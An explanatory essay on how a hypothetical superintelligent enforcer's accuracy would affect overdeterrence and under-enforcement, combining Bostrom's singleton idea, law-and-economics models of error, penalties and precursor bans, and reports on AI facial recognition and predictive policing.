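# Enforcement accuracy and the shadow of a superintelligent enforcer

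## What an enforcer's shadow is and how accuracy might change it

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom suggested that a machine singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life. It could be a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guaranteed security or did a few other minimal jobs of government and left the rest to the inhabitants.

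Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and other coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanagement and a tendency to expand their own powers, though some would.

An enforcer with few prohibitions may still constrain people heavily. People give up things it never forbade in order to avoid its penalties, its mistakes and its possible future decisions. How much they give up may depend on how accurate the enforcer is. An enforcer that never mistook an innocent act for a guilty one would give innocent people less to fear, but it would also leave no part of life unpoliced, and people may value having some parts that are.

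### Mandate, shadow and slack

Suppose a superintelligent enforcer's only rule is a ban on building a certain biological weapon, an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person and kills on a large scale. Everything else in biology stays legal, but biologists must still decide which experiments to run.

The enforcer's mandate is the list of acts it is meant to prevent, which here has a single entry. The enforcer's shadow is the permitted conduct that people give up or alter because the enforcer exists. Suppose a virologist wants to know why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another. The answer would help vaccine designers, but the work resembles an early step towards the weapon, so she picks a duller project. She has broken no rule and nobody has told her to stop, but the lost experiment is still part of the shadow. Economists call a loss like this overdeterrence when fear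 of sanctions causes it.

Slack is the opposite case, in which forbidden conduct goes undetected or unpunished. In the biologists' world, slack would be a weapons laboratory that the enforcer never finds. Ordinary legal systems have a lot of slack. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that no agency can investigate or prosecute every technical violation, so agencies choose their cases. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt attributes this partial enforcement to the limited reasoning and administrative capacity of people and their organisations. A superintelligence might not have these limits.

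An enforcer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted act that it treats as a violation, such as the virologist's experiment mistaken for weapons work. A false negative is a violation that it misses or mistakes for a permitted act. Accuracy is how reliably the enforcer tells violations from permitted acts, counting both errors. It differs from the detection probability, which is the chance that an act comes to the enforcer's attention at all. Suppose, for illustration, that biologists run a million permitted experiments a year while ten groups try to build the weapon. An enforcer that examines every experiment and misjudges one permitted experiment in a thousand will accuse a thousand innocent teams and catch at most ten guilty groups. If it examined only a tenth of the experiments, it would accuse about a hundred innocent teams, so increasing detection tenfold without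 improving judgement also increases false accusations tenfold.

### Where the shadow comes from

The virologist might have any of several reasons for dropping her experiment, and they respond quite differently to a better enforcer.

1. The penalties are harsh. If a conviction means the end of her laboratory and a life in prison, a very small chance of it can outweigh the value of the experiment.
2. The enforcer makes false positives, and she may be one of them.
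3. The line is unclear. She cannot tell in advance which experiments count as building the weapon, so she keeps a distance from anything that might. That distance is a caution margin.
4. The enforcer has added a precursor ban, which is a ban on a harmless earlier step because the later harm is hard to catch in time. It might forbid all work on transmission, including hers. (She then obeys a rule, but one that exists only because the enforcer cannot wait.)
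5. She dislikes being watched, even by a watcher that will never accuse her.
6. She fears what the enforcer may forbid next. Ten years of training in a field are a poor investment if the field may be illegal by the end of them.
7. The enforcer has standing power over her. It could interfere at will, whether or not it ever does, and some philosophers hold that this alone makes a person less free.

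Accuracy directly affects penalties, false positives, unclear lines and precursor bans. A more accurate enforcer has fewer false positives by definition. A consistent judge also makes the line easier to learn, especially if it answers questions before an experiment starts. An enforcer that can tell a vaccine project from a weapons project at a late stage has less need to ban the early stage they share. Accuracy is less closely tied to penalties. Authorities often set penalties high to make up for a low chance of catching anyone, and economic models give conditions under which better enforcement permits milder ones. But accuracy only makes milder penalties possible, and a cruel enforcer could be both accurate and harsh.

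The shadow's remaining sources have little to do with error. More accuracy may even require more watching. Accuracy also doesn't limit what the enforcer will forbid next year. Kolt considers AI systems that adapt their rules in real time, and argues that such rules would lack the generality and publicity people expect of law and would amount to arbitrary power. As for standing power, Bostrom observed that a badly governed state today faces outside checks: rivals overtake it, neighbours intervene, people emigrate, and better-run societies serve as models for reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, likewise lists the loss of any choice between ruling systems among the costs, and even perfectly accurate convictions would not restore that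 choice.

### Detecting, judging and predicting

An accurate enforcer needs three separate abilities: noticing acts, judging whether they violate its mandate, and, if it is to step in before the harm, predicting what people will do. AI systems already contribute to all three in law enforcement, with uneven results.

Detection has advanced the most. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people led to 173 arrests in Croydon, in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. The police also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year, though comparing two years cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in Croydon. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed more than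 200 uses of AI, deployed or in development, almost 40% more than six months before, according to Tech Policy Press's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. The additions included tools to process tips and review social media. Britain also plans a national police AI hub, which could free up to 3,000 officers from paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). Officers' time matters as much as cameras here, because a shortage of staff is one reason slack exists.

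An enforcer that has identified a person may still know very little about what that person has done. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested 7 of them for breaching orders or notification requirements. Even if the cameras identified all 86 correctly, officers had to stop them to find out which had broken a rule.

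Most of the known failures are failures of judgement. Facial recognition software returns candidates, which are faces that resemble the one in the picture. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated candidates as probable cause, the standard US law sets for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). The people they arrested included an innocent 38-year-old father, who lost $45,000 as well as his liberty, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). A court order separated him from his daughter, and a police report on the case remained after a judge ordered it expunged. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked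 to the technology in recent years. This count covers only known cases, and there is no total number of searches to compare it with, so it gives no error rate. The Jacksonville arrests illustrate how a weak match becomes a false positive once the people in charge stop checking. The law professor Jeffrey Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), discusses police reliance on AI partly in terms of "cognitive surrender", the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of reasoning for oneself.

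AI plays a smaller part in the judgements that courts make. Mihalovich and Johnson reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that superior courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos. The courts are testing it mainly in civil cases and are considering it for criminal ones. Court officials told reporters that judges must review and edit the drafts, according to KFI AM 640's *California Courts Test AI Clerk, Public Unaware of Case Use* (2026). A litigant who suspects that a judge skipped this step may have little recourse against the judge personally. In August 2026 a US court held that judicial immunity covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI for an order, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

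Prediction is the most contentious of the three. Its older form forecasts where crime will happen, since crime is not randomly distributed. Even this form is among the most debated and misunderstood strategies in American policing, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. A newer form picks out individuals. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that units of the US Border Patrol analyse financial and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one such stop, in which the officer could cite an obstructed licence plate while the financial analysis behind the stop stayed hidden. The driver could not have avoided that stop by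 learning exactly what the law prohibits, because the real reason for it was not a violation.

A superintelligent enforcer might be excellent at all three tasks. But before then, detection could easily improve faster than judgement, as it has so far. The million-experiment calculation suggests that people would then have more reason to fear doing honest work.

### Two opposed predictions

On one view, an accurate enforcer leaves people freer to do what is permitted. If it never misjudges the virologist, she can safely do permitted work that is close to what is forbidden. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cited here as *Position* (2026), treats predictable, uniformly applied rules as a precondition of large-scale cooperation, since strangers can deal with one another only if they know how the rules will affect them. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American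 local ordinances, defines enforcement discretion as the degree to which a citizen's exposure to enforcement depends on official choice rather than on the citizen's own conduct. Discretion is high when a law makes many people eligible targets and leaves officials free to choose among them. An enforcer that acted on every violation and on nothing else would bring discretion close to zero, and people could then control their exposure entirely through their own conduct. Even Kolt, who is mostly worried about AI enforcement, grants in a footnote that AI systems might produce more consistent laws and so strengthen the rule of law.

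Kolt's main prediction is the opposite. Superhuman AI could for the first time make "perfect enforcement" possible, discovering and penalising even the most minor infractions, and he thinks this would probably change people's relationship with law for the worse. It could crush civil disobedience against unjust laws. It could also obstruct legal reform, because people who try to challenge a law might be penalised under it before any court had heard them. Legal scholars have raised such worries since the 2000s. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated umpiring, summarises their reasons for doubting perfect enforcement: disobedience is sometimes productive, emergencies call for human judgement, and social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

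These arguments can obscure a drawback of slack. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that because agencies must choose their cases, they may choose them strategically. The driver with the obstructed plate had benefited from slack until an official found a use for the rule. Uniform enforcement of the plate rule would have meant fines for many drivers, but officials could not have used the rule as a pretext for stopping one of them.

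The two predictions are compatible because one concerns permitted conduct that people now avoid, and the other concerns forbidden conduct that they now get away with. An enforcer with full detection and no errors could shrink the shadow and abolish slack at the same time. Whether people would be better off would depend largely on the mandate. Hardly anyone in the biologists' world would miss the freedom to build the weapon undetected. People would lose much more if the mandate contained every traffic rule, drug law and restriction on protest now in force.

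But even a one-line mandate can go wrong. Its drafters might define the weapon so broadly that the definition also covers a live vaccine made from the same virus. Under a lax enforcer, somebody might make the vaccine anyway, and its success would be the best argument for redrafting the rule. A perfect enforcer would prevent anyone from making the vaccine, and this wouldn't count as an error, because accuracy measures how well the enforcer applies the mandate as written, not whether the mandate is right.

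### Why the evidence is indirect

No enforcer like this exists, so nobody can observe its effects. Economic models can show what follows if error rates fall to zero, but only for people who behave as the models assume. In experiments, researchers can vary accuracy while holding everything else fixed, but usually with small stakes and over a short time. Speed cameras and similar systems enforce rules outside the lab, but each covers a narrow kind of conduct and leaves appeals to human officials. Police states and arms treaties are closer in scale, but the quality of their information never changed while the rest of their politics stayed the same. Legal and philosophical argument can establish what would count as a loss of freedom, but not how much freedom people would lose.

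The shadow is also harder to measure than slack. Investigators who look hard enough can uncover some hidden violations, but an experiment that a biologist decided not to run usually leaves no record. The Croydon figures count arrests and crimes, but not the innocent people who took another street to avoid the cameras. Researchers can ask people what they have given up, but their answers are about authorities they can hope to vote out or escape by moving abroad.

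## Models in which accuracy lowers penalties and excess caution

Economists who study law enforcement usually begin with a person who decides whether to break a rule by comparing what she would gain with what she can expect to lose. Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker formalized the argument in 1968. The people in these models are better informed and more calculating than most real offenders, but the models let economists do something impossible with a real police force, which is to set the error rate to zero and work out what else changes.

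### Errors and the size of the fine

Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) gives the standard treatment of errors. In their model, a person would gain g from a forbidden act, the detection probability is p, and the fine is f. Once a case comes to its attention, the enforcer acquits a guilty person with probability eA (a false negative) and convicts an innocent one with probability eC (a false positive).

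If she commits the act, she gains g and expects to pay p(1 − eA)f. If she doesn't, she still expects to pay p × eC × f, because the enforcer examines innocent people too and gets some of them wrong. So she offends if g − p(1 − eA)f is greater than −p × eC × f, which rearranges to:

g > (1 − eA − eC)pf

The right-hand side is the extra punishment she faces if she offends. Mistaken acquittals reduce it because they let some offenders go unpunished. Mistaken convictions reduce it just as much, because someone who may have to pay anyway has less to lose by offending, a point that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png. An enforcer that convicted half of the guilty and half of the innocent would deter nobody, no matter how large its fines were.

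Suppose the act does 100 of harm, and the enforcer wants people to commit it only if they gain more than that. (Economists usually have acts like pollution or illegal parking in mind here, not weapons.) The right-hand side must then equal 100. If p is 0.5, eA is 0.2 and eC is 0.1, the fine must be about 286. An innocent person has a 5% chance of paying it, so her expected loss is about 14. Under perfect enforcement, where p is 1 and both errors are zero, the fine is 100 and the innocent person loses nothing.

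In this example, innocent people benefit from better judgement but not from better detection. If p rose to 1 and the error rates stayed the same, the fine could fall to 143, but twice as many innocent people would pay it, so the expected cost to each would still be 14. If the errors fell to zero and p stayed at 0.5, the fine would be 200 and innocent people would pay nothing. An innocent person's expected cost is 100 × eC / (1 − eA − eC), which does not depend on p. Reducing only mistaken acquittals would also help innocent people, because a smaller fine could then deter offenders. With eA at zero and eC still at 0.1, the expected cost falls from 14 to 11.

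That cost is one way an enforcer casts a shadow, because it acts like a tax on any activity that brings people under examination. A biologist who values a permitted line of work at less than 14 will give it up. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions reduce participation in this way, and that raising the fine to make up for errors reduces it further. Png proposed subsidising the activity. In the example, the state would have to pay every biologist 14 to offset the risk of a wrongful fine, but it would not need to pay them anything if enforcement were perfect.

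In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked why a society should pay to reduce error. Part of the answer is that an accurate enforcer can deter just as well with less punishment, at least in models where people choose only between a harmful act and doing nothing. In the example, an offender expects to pay 114 with the errors and 100 without them. This difference matters little for fines, which only transfer money, but it matters more for prison terms, which harm the prisoner and cost everyone else money.

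### Why an accurate enforcer could still be harsh

The enforcer doesn't have to choose the fine of 100. Becker pointed out that hiring inspectors costs money but raising fines doesn't, so an enforcer can save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more. If the most anyone can pay is 10,000, then in the example with errors, a fine of that amount with a detection probability of about 1.4% deters as much as a fine of 286 with a probability of 50%, and it requires far less policing.

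Polinsky and Shavell show that this argument still holds when the enforcer makes errors. As long as detection is costly and people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they stand to lose, the best fine is the largest possible one, whatever the error rates. If the enforcer stopped making errors, it could cut the detection rate from 1.4% to 1%, but it would have no reason to cut the fine, so it might use the whole benefit of accuracy to shrink the police budget.

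Many economists have found the maximal fine unrealistic, and several changes to the model make it no longer optimal. The most important is to assume that people are risk-averse. With the fine at 10,000, an innocent person's expected cost is still 14, but she now faces a 1 in 700 chance of losing everything she owns, and most people would much rather pay 14 for certain. Since law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, Polinsky and Shavell say that sparing them this risk can justify a substantially lower fine. Another objection is that maximal penalties give offenders no reason to stop at a lesser crime. If kidnapping and murder both carry the maximum, a kidnapper has nothing further to lose by killing the victim.

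Becker's argument also depends heavily on the cost of detection, which a superintelligent enforcer might make very small. If detection is free and people are risk-neutral, the enforcer has no reason to prefer harsh, rare fines to mild, certain ones, since both deter equally well and neither saves money. If people are at all risk-averse, mild, certain fines are better. Polinsky and Shavell find that when detection is free and the enforcer makes no errors, the best detection probability is one and the best fine equals the harm.

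Penalties for petty offences can also be lower when a single detection effort covers many offences. A police officer at the roadside sees litterers as well as speeding drivers. An authority that watches closely enough to catch the gravest offences will also catch petty ones, and Polinsky and Shavell find that fines for the petty offences should then be well below the maximum. If a global enforcer watched every laboratory for weapons work and its mandate also included minor safety rules, it would not need severe penalties for breaking those rules.

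For the weapon itself, though, accuracy would not lower the fine. The best fine in the model is the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the most a person can pay. An engineered plague would do so much harm that the fine would reach this limit even with certain detection and flawless judgement. Fines alone would therefore not be enough, and the enforcer would have to threaten a worse penalty.

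Even if detection were free, the best prison sentences might still be long. If people dread each further year in prison more than the one before, rare long sentences can deter as well as common short ones while keeping fewer people in prison at any one time. Polinsky and Shavell also think the opposite assumption is plausible, that the first years hurt most because of the stigma and the shock. In that case, shorter and more certain sentences may be better.

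Under such a mandate, accuracy can remove the threat to innocent people. At the earlier error rate of one permitted experiment in a thousand, a virologist who runs 40 experiments in her career would have about a 4% chance of being wrongly accused of mass murder, and few people would be likely to enter a profession with that risk. At one mistake in a million, her chance would be 0.004%, while the penalty for real weapons work would be just as severe.

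At an error rate of one in a million, the chance of a mistake over her career would be 0.004%, though the penalty for real weapons work would be the same.

### Keeping clear of the line

In the models so far, people either offend or don't. But many rules concern matters of degree, such as how carefully a laboratory contains its samples, and people can protect themselves from error by doing more than the rule requires. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when people will do this.

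One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to the neighbouring fields. It chooses a level of risk, x, and it doesn't know exactly where a court will draw the line. L(x) is the expected damage at that level of risk, and F(x) is the chance that the court will find the railway liable and make it pay for all the damage. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the railway's net gain from running slightly more risk is:

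[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The term before the minus sign is positive because the railway may escape liability for the extra damage, which tempts it to be careless. The term after the minus sign is the increase in its chance of having to pay the whole bill, which pushes it to be too careful. Either effect can be larger. Calfee and Craswell show that errors don't cancel out even when a court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. They also note that a known line combined with inaccurate measurement of conduct has the same marginal effect as an uncertain line.

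The caution margin depends on the enforcer's accuracy, as a simple example illustrates. Suppose a laboratory must take at least 10 units of care over containment, and each unit costs it 1. The enforcer measures the laboratory's care with a normally distributed error and imposes a penalty of 20 if the measurement is below 10. The laboratory chooses how much care to take by minimising its spending on care plus its expected penalties.

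| Standard deviation of the error | Care chosen, penalty of 20 | Care chosen, penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 25.44 |
| 5 | 14.83 | 21.77 |
| 2 | 13.33 | 15.43 |
| 1 | 12.04 | 12.96 |
| 0.1 | 10.30 | 10.37 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

When the error has a standard deviation of 2, the laboratory takes a third more care than the rule requires and still has a 5% chance of a penalty. At 0.1 it takes almost no extra care, and with no error it takes exactly the care required. Accuracy also reduces how much caution harsher penalties add. Multiplying the penalty by ten adds about 0.9 units of care when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.07 when it is 0.1. A cruel but very accurate enforcer would therefore cause little excess caution in people who knew how accurate it was.

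In the top row, when the standard deviation is 7 and the penalty is 20, the laboratory takes no care at all, because care does too little to improve its chances. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 makes the laboratory excessively careful. A gradually improving enforcer could therefore increase excess caution before reducing it.

Excess caution can also be reduced without improving accuracy. The laboratory leaves a margin because even a slight shortfall brings the full penalty. If the penalty instead started at zero and rose by 2 for each unit of measured shortfall, the laboratory would take exactly 10 units of care at any of these error levels. Calfee and Craswell find in general that nobody overcomplies when offenders pay only for the harm beyond what the rule permits. The enforcer could also allow a tolerance. With a standard deviation of 1 and a penalty of 20, the laboratory would take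 10.04 units of care if the enforcer announced that it would act only on measurements below 8. Both remedies suit rules that can be broken by degrees. They are harder to apply to a ban on creating a plague, because it is hard to see what violation would be slight enough for a small penalty, and a tolerance could be fatal.

In the previous, yes-or-no model, errors weaken deterrence, so the enforcer should raise its fines above the harm. In Calfee and Craswell's model, however, errors may already be making people too careful, and the best fine can be smaller than the harm. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that lawmakers should multiply penalties to make up for uncertain detection but not for uncertain law. A real authority will often not know which problem it has. A perfect enforcer wouldn't need to know, because a fine equal to the harm is right in both models when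 detection is certain, the line is clear and there are no errors.

### What people can foresee

Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, describes the ideal that these results point to. If perfectly accurate judgement cost nothing, every harmful act would receive the appropriate sanction, and fear of mistakes would not deter any harmless act. Kaplow compares this world to a frictionless universe and uses it as a starting point, then spends the rest of the article on how things differ when information is expensive.

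Even if an enforcer could easily get information, its accuracy could change people's behaviour only as far as they can foresee its judgement when they act. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) makes this point about compensation. A court might calculate exactly what an accident victim would have earned, but this precision doesn't make drivers more careful, because they can't know beforehand whom they might hit.

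In Calfee and Craswell's model, the uncertainty is the railway's uncertainty about how the court will rule. A court that applies a consistent theory of negligence the railway's managers can't follow therefore affects the railway in the same way as one that rules at random. A superintelligence might likewise sort experiments into harmless and dangerous without a mistake, but on grounds no biologist could have predicted. Virologists and other biologists would then keep as wide a safety margin as they would under a fallible judge. To narrow it, they would need to know in advance how the enforcer will classify their work, or at least trust it to recognize work they know to be harmless.

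This depends partly on how the enforcer states its mandate. Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge supplies afterwards. A dry cleaner can look up a rule on how to dispose of hazardous fluids, but under a standard it has to guess what a judge will later call proper. More dry cleaners will comply under the rule, even if a judge would require the same thing. Kaplow adds that finer distinctions in the law are useful only if people find them worth learning, and that many sensibly won't. An enforcer could remove much of the effort of learning the law by explaining to each biologist in a minute where the line is, but not by publishing a million pages of exact rules.

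An accurate verdict may also come too late. Kaplow points out that proceedings can discourage harmless conduct even when acquittal is virtually certain, because the innocent person still has to pay to defend herself. If the enforcer closes a virologist's laboratory for six months and then clears her of everything, its final judgement contains no false positive, but she has still lost the time, and other virologists will notice. To remove this part of the shadow, the enforcer has to recognise innocent work early and with little burden on the people doing it.

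### What an enforcer does with a better test

How many innocent people the enforcer accuses depends on its evidence threshold as well as the quality of its test. Suppose a test gives every experiment a suspicion score. Harmless experiments score 0 on average and weapons experiments score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A better test raises the average score of weapons experiments to 3.

| Test | Evidence threshold | Harmless experiments accused | Weapons experiments caught |
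|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| Better | 2.64 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Better | 2 | 2% | 84% |
| Better | 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| Better | 1 | 16% | 98% |

The enforcer can use the better test to cut false accusations by more than 90%, to catch far more weapons projects, or to do some of each. It can also lower its threshold so far that it accuses three times as many innocent people as before.

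For conduct that has already happened, Kaplow argues that the right threshold depends on how people will respond to that threshold. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. The enforcer should keep lowering it as long as the harm prevented, minus what the deterred people would have gained, exceeds the value of the harmless acts lost. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty is not part of this calculation, because the threshold affects what other people do next and cannot change what the defendant did. At a given threshold, a more accurate system deters more harmful acts and discourages fewer harmless ones.

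Kaplow also considers protecting harmless conduct by narrowing the prohibition itself. In his basic model, raising the evidence threshold works better because it releases the people against whom the evidence is weakest, whereas an extra condition in the law also releases some against whom it is strong. On this argument, drafters who want to protect vaccine research should define the weapon by the harm it does and require stronger proof from the enforcer, rather than add exceptions that a weapon-maker could also use.

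Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020) show in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* that when the authority resets its threshold to deter as much crime as possible, a better test always lowers the sum of the two error rates but may raise one of them. Earlier work, including Kaplow and Shavell's, had assumed that greater accuracy lowers both.

They then let voters choose the threshold. For serious crimes, under an assumption about how the test improves, the typical voter wants fewer false positives as accuracy rises. For minor offences, she may want more. In their numerical example, better accuracy raises her preferred rate of wrongful conviction from 1.3% to 3.8%. Their formula implies that the share of offenders convicted rises from about 6% to 27%, so deterrence also rises a lot. But total welfare falls, because punishment is costly and a law-abiding voter gives too little weight to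 what offenders suffer. The example shows only that this can happen, but it does mean that a promise of better technology is incomplete without a promise about the threshold.

The suspicion scores can help explain the result for serious crimes. An enforcer that greatly fears missing a weapon might put a thousand times as much weight on its rate of missed weapons as on its rate of false accusations. With the old test, it would do best to treat 99% of harmless experiments as suspect. With the better test, the figure is still 79%. It falls to 3% if weapons experiments score 6 on average, and to about one in 120,000 if they score 10. An enforcer guarding against catastrophe therefore has the most to gain from accuracy, but a moderately good test would still lead it to suspect most harmless experiments.

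### Who gains when uncertainty falls

Most of these models are about what is best for society as a whole. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, instead examine whether people subject to the law would prefer it to be more certain. They assume that these people are risk-neutral, so risk aversion can't explain the answer.

Suppose that an authority pursues bad violations more often than slight ones, so that a firm's chance of punishment equals the amount by which its care falls short of the required level. A firm that takes 0.5 units of care is safe if the required level is certainly 0.5. If the required level is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the average is the same, but the firm now has a 10% chance of punishment. It falls short by 0.2 half of the time, and it gets no reward for exceeding the required level the other half. Baker and Raskolnikov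 prove that greater uncertainty about the required level always hurts the firm, even when the firm can adjust its care in response. Uncertainty about the facts, such as faulty measurements, hurts it in the same way. Both kinds of uncertainty also hurt the firm when penalties grow with the size of the violation.

Uncertainty about the detection rate or the size of the penalty does no such harm. A risk-neutral firm that doesn't know whether the inspection rate is 20% or 80% is no worse off than one that knows it is 50%. This suggests that an enforcer could keep its methods of surveillance secret at little cost to such firms, provided that it was open about what it forbids. (Baker and Raskolnikov find that firms can even benefit from vague law when a cautious regulator has to approve their plans in advance, which is a different kind of enforcement.)

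Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey as evidence that businesses value clarity. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions while governments were rewriting international tax rules, and three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Their answers did not commit them to paying more, and Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that cautious managers or a fear of bankruptcy could produce the same preference. Raskolnikov's simulations in *Probabilistic Compliance* also suggest that clarity is valuable, since people facing less uncertainty tend to take more compliant positions and keep more of their gains.

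The proof about selective enforcement applies only when the enforcer lets some violations go. As Baker and Raskolnikov note, an authority cannot otherwise concentrate on the worst ones. A superintelligent enforcer might act on every violation, and unless its penalties grew with the size of the violation, lower uncertainty would then have an ambiguous effect on the people it polices.

In the containment example, with a penalty of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, the laboratory takes no care and expects to lose 13.8 in penalties. As the standard deviation shrinks to about 6, its total cost, including care, rises to 19. The total then falls, reaching 10 when the error is zero. A laboratory that always took the required 10 units of care, and more whenever that saved it money, would never be worse off as accuracy improved. Its total would stay at 20 until the standard deviation fell to about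 8, then fall steadily to 10. The laboratory that loses at first had been taking no care and relying on the enforcer's mistakes to escape punishment.

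## Models of prediction and the banning of harmless early steps

In the models so far, the enforcer punishes people after they act. But a prison sentence can't undo a plague, and somebody willing to release one may not care about prison. To prevent harms like this, the enforcer has to step in earlier, often before anyone has done anything harmful.

Authorities already ban harmless early steps when the final harm comes too fast or is too hard to see. Many countries limit sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy, because people can turn it into methamphetamine and pharmacies are easier to monitor than home drug labs. Legal scholars call such offences proxy crimes. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) describes them as conduct that the law punishes only to target other, harmful conduct. Many scholars of criminal law think people don't deserve punishment for such acts, and others worry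 these laws add to mass incarceration.

How much harm a precursor ban does depends on what else people use the precursor for. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this might close every physics department. Once the secret got out, it might confiscate glass and batteries from people who were nearly all harmless, and execute people on the spot for keeping them.

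### Deciding whether to let people proceed

Kaplow treats decisions about proposed conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant or approve a drug, separately from the punishment of past acts. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty does not affect Kaplow's threshold for punishing past acts. But an authority that rules on a proposal decides whether that act takes place, so the probability that the act is harmful matters a great deal.

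Let p be the probability that the act is harmful, H the net harm it would then do (after subtracting the actor's own gain), and B the benefit if it is harmless. The authority should refuse permission when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

To find p, the authority starts with the base rate, the share of all applicants who are harmful, and adjusts it for the evidence about this applicant.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to run an experiment and 1% of them would cause harm. Each harmless experiment has a benefit of 1 unit, and each harmful one does 1,000 units of harm. If the authority can't tell which applicants are harmful, the expected harm per applicant is 10 and the expected benefit is 0.99, so it refuses everyone, including 9,900 harmless people.

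Now suppose the authority has a predictor that catches 99% of harmful applicants and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 99 people of each kind. That leaves one harmful person, who will do harm of 1,000, and 9,801 harmless people, whose work is worth 9,801 in total. Because the work is worth more than the harm, the authority can let them all proceed, and wrongful refusals fall from 9,900 to 99.

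Half of the people it still refuses are harmless, although the predictor is right 99% of the time, because harmless applicants outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. An authority that refused only those who were more likely than not to be harmful would let all 198 of these people proceed, and would accept 99,000 of harm for 99 of benefit. For this reason, Kaplow rejects "more likely than not" as a general test. He compares it to a doctor who requires the same chance of success before recommending vitamins as before recommending brain surgery.

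### When a single miss is catastrophic

The result changes when harmful people are very rare but can do enormous damage. For example, suppose one of a million biologists would release a plague, causing harm of 200 million, while harmless work is again worth 1 per person. With no predictor, the enforcer should ban the work, since it would give up benefits of about a million to prevent 200 times as much harm.

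A predictor that catches 99% of harmful people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones is still not accurate enough to justify lifting the ban. A 1% chance of missing the one dangerous biologist means an expected harm of 2 million, while the harmless biologists whom the predictor clears would produce benefits of only about 999,000. Each person it clears has about a one in 100 million chance of being dangerous, down from one in a million, but that chance must be below one in 200 million for the benefits to outweigh the expected harm. The enforcer should therefore keep the ban until the predictor misses fewer than about 0.5% of harmful people.

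Innocent people would then benefit almost all at once. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would free none of them, but raising it further to 99.6% would free all but about 1,000. Eliminating the wrongful flags would not lift the ban, because the misses keep it in place.

The enforcer could also reduce its misses by flagging more people. If suspicion scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example of a better test, but with the curves far enough apart to produce these error rates, the best threshold would flag about 4% of harmless biologists. The enforcer could let the other 96% work and miss only about one dangerous person in 9,000. But this requires every dangerous person to look at least slightly unusual. If one in a hundred dangerous people leaves no trace until it is too late, lowering the threshold won't catch them, and the enforcer should keep the ban.

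The base rate matters just as much. If only one biologist in a billion were dangerous, the risk would already be below one in 200 million, so the enforcer could let everyone work without a predictor.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

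His argument about weapons that individuals could make depends on there being people whom no penalty deters. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. If the materials were available everywhere and each such person could destroy a city, punishment wouldn't save civilization even if the police caught every one of them afterwards. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack.

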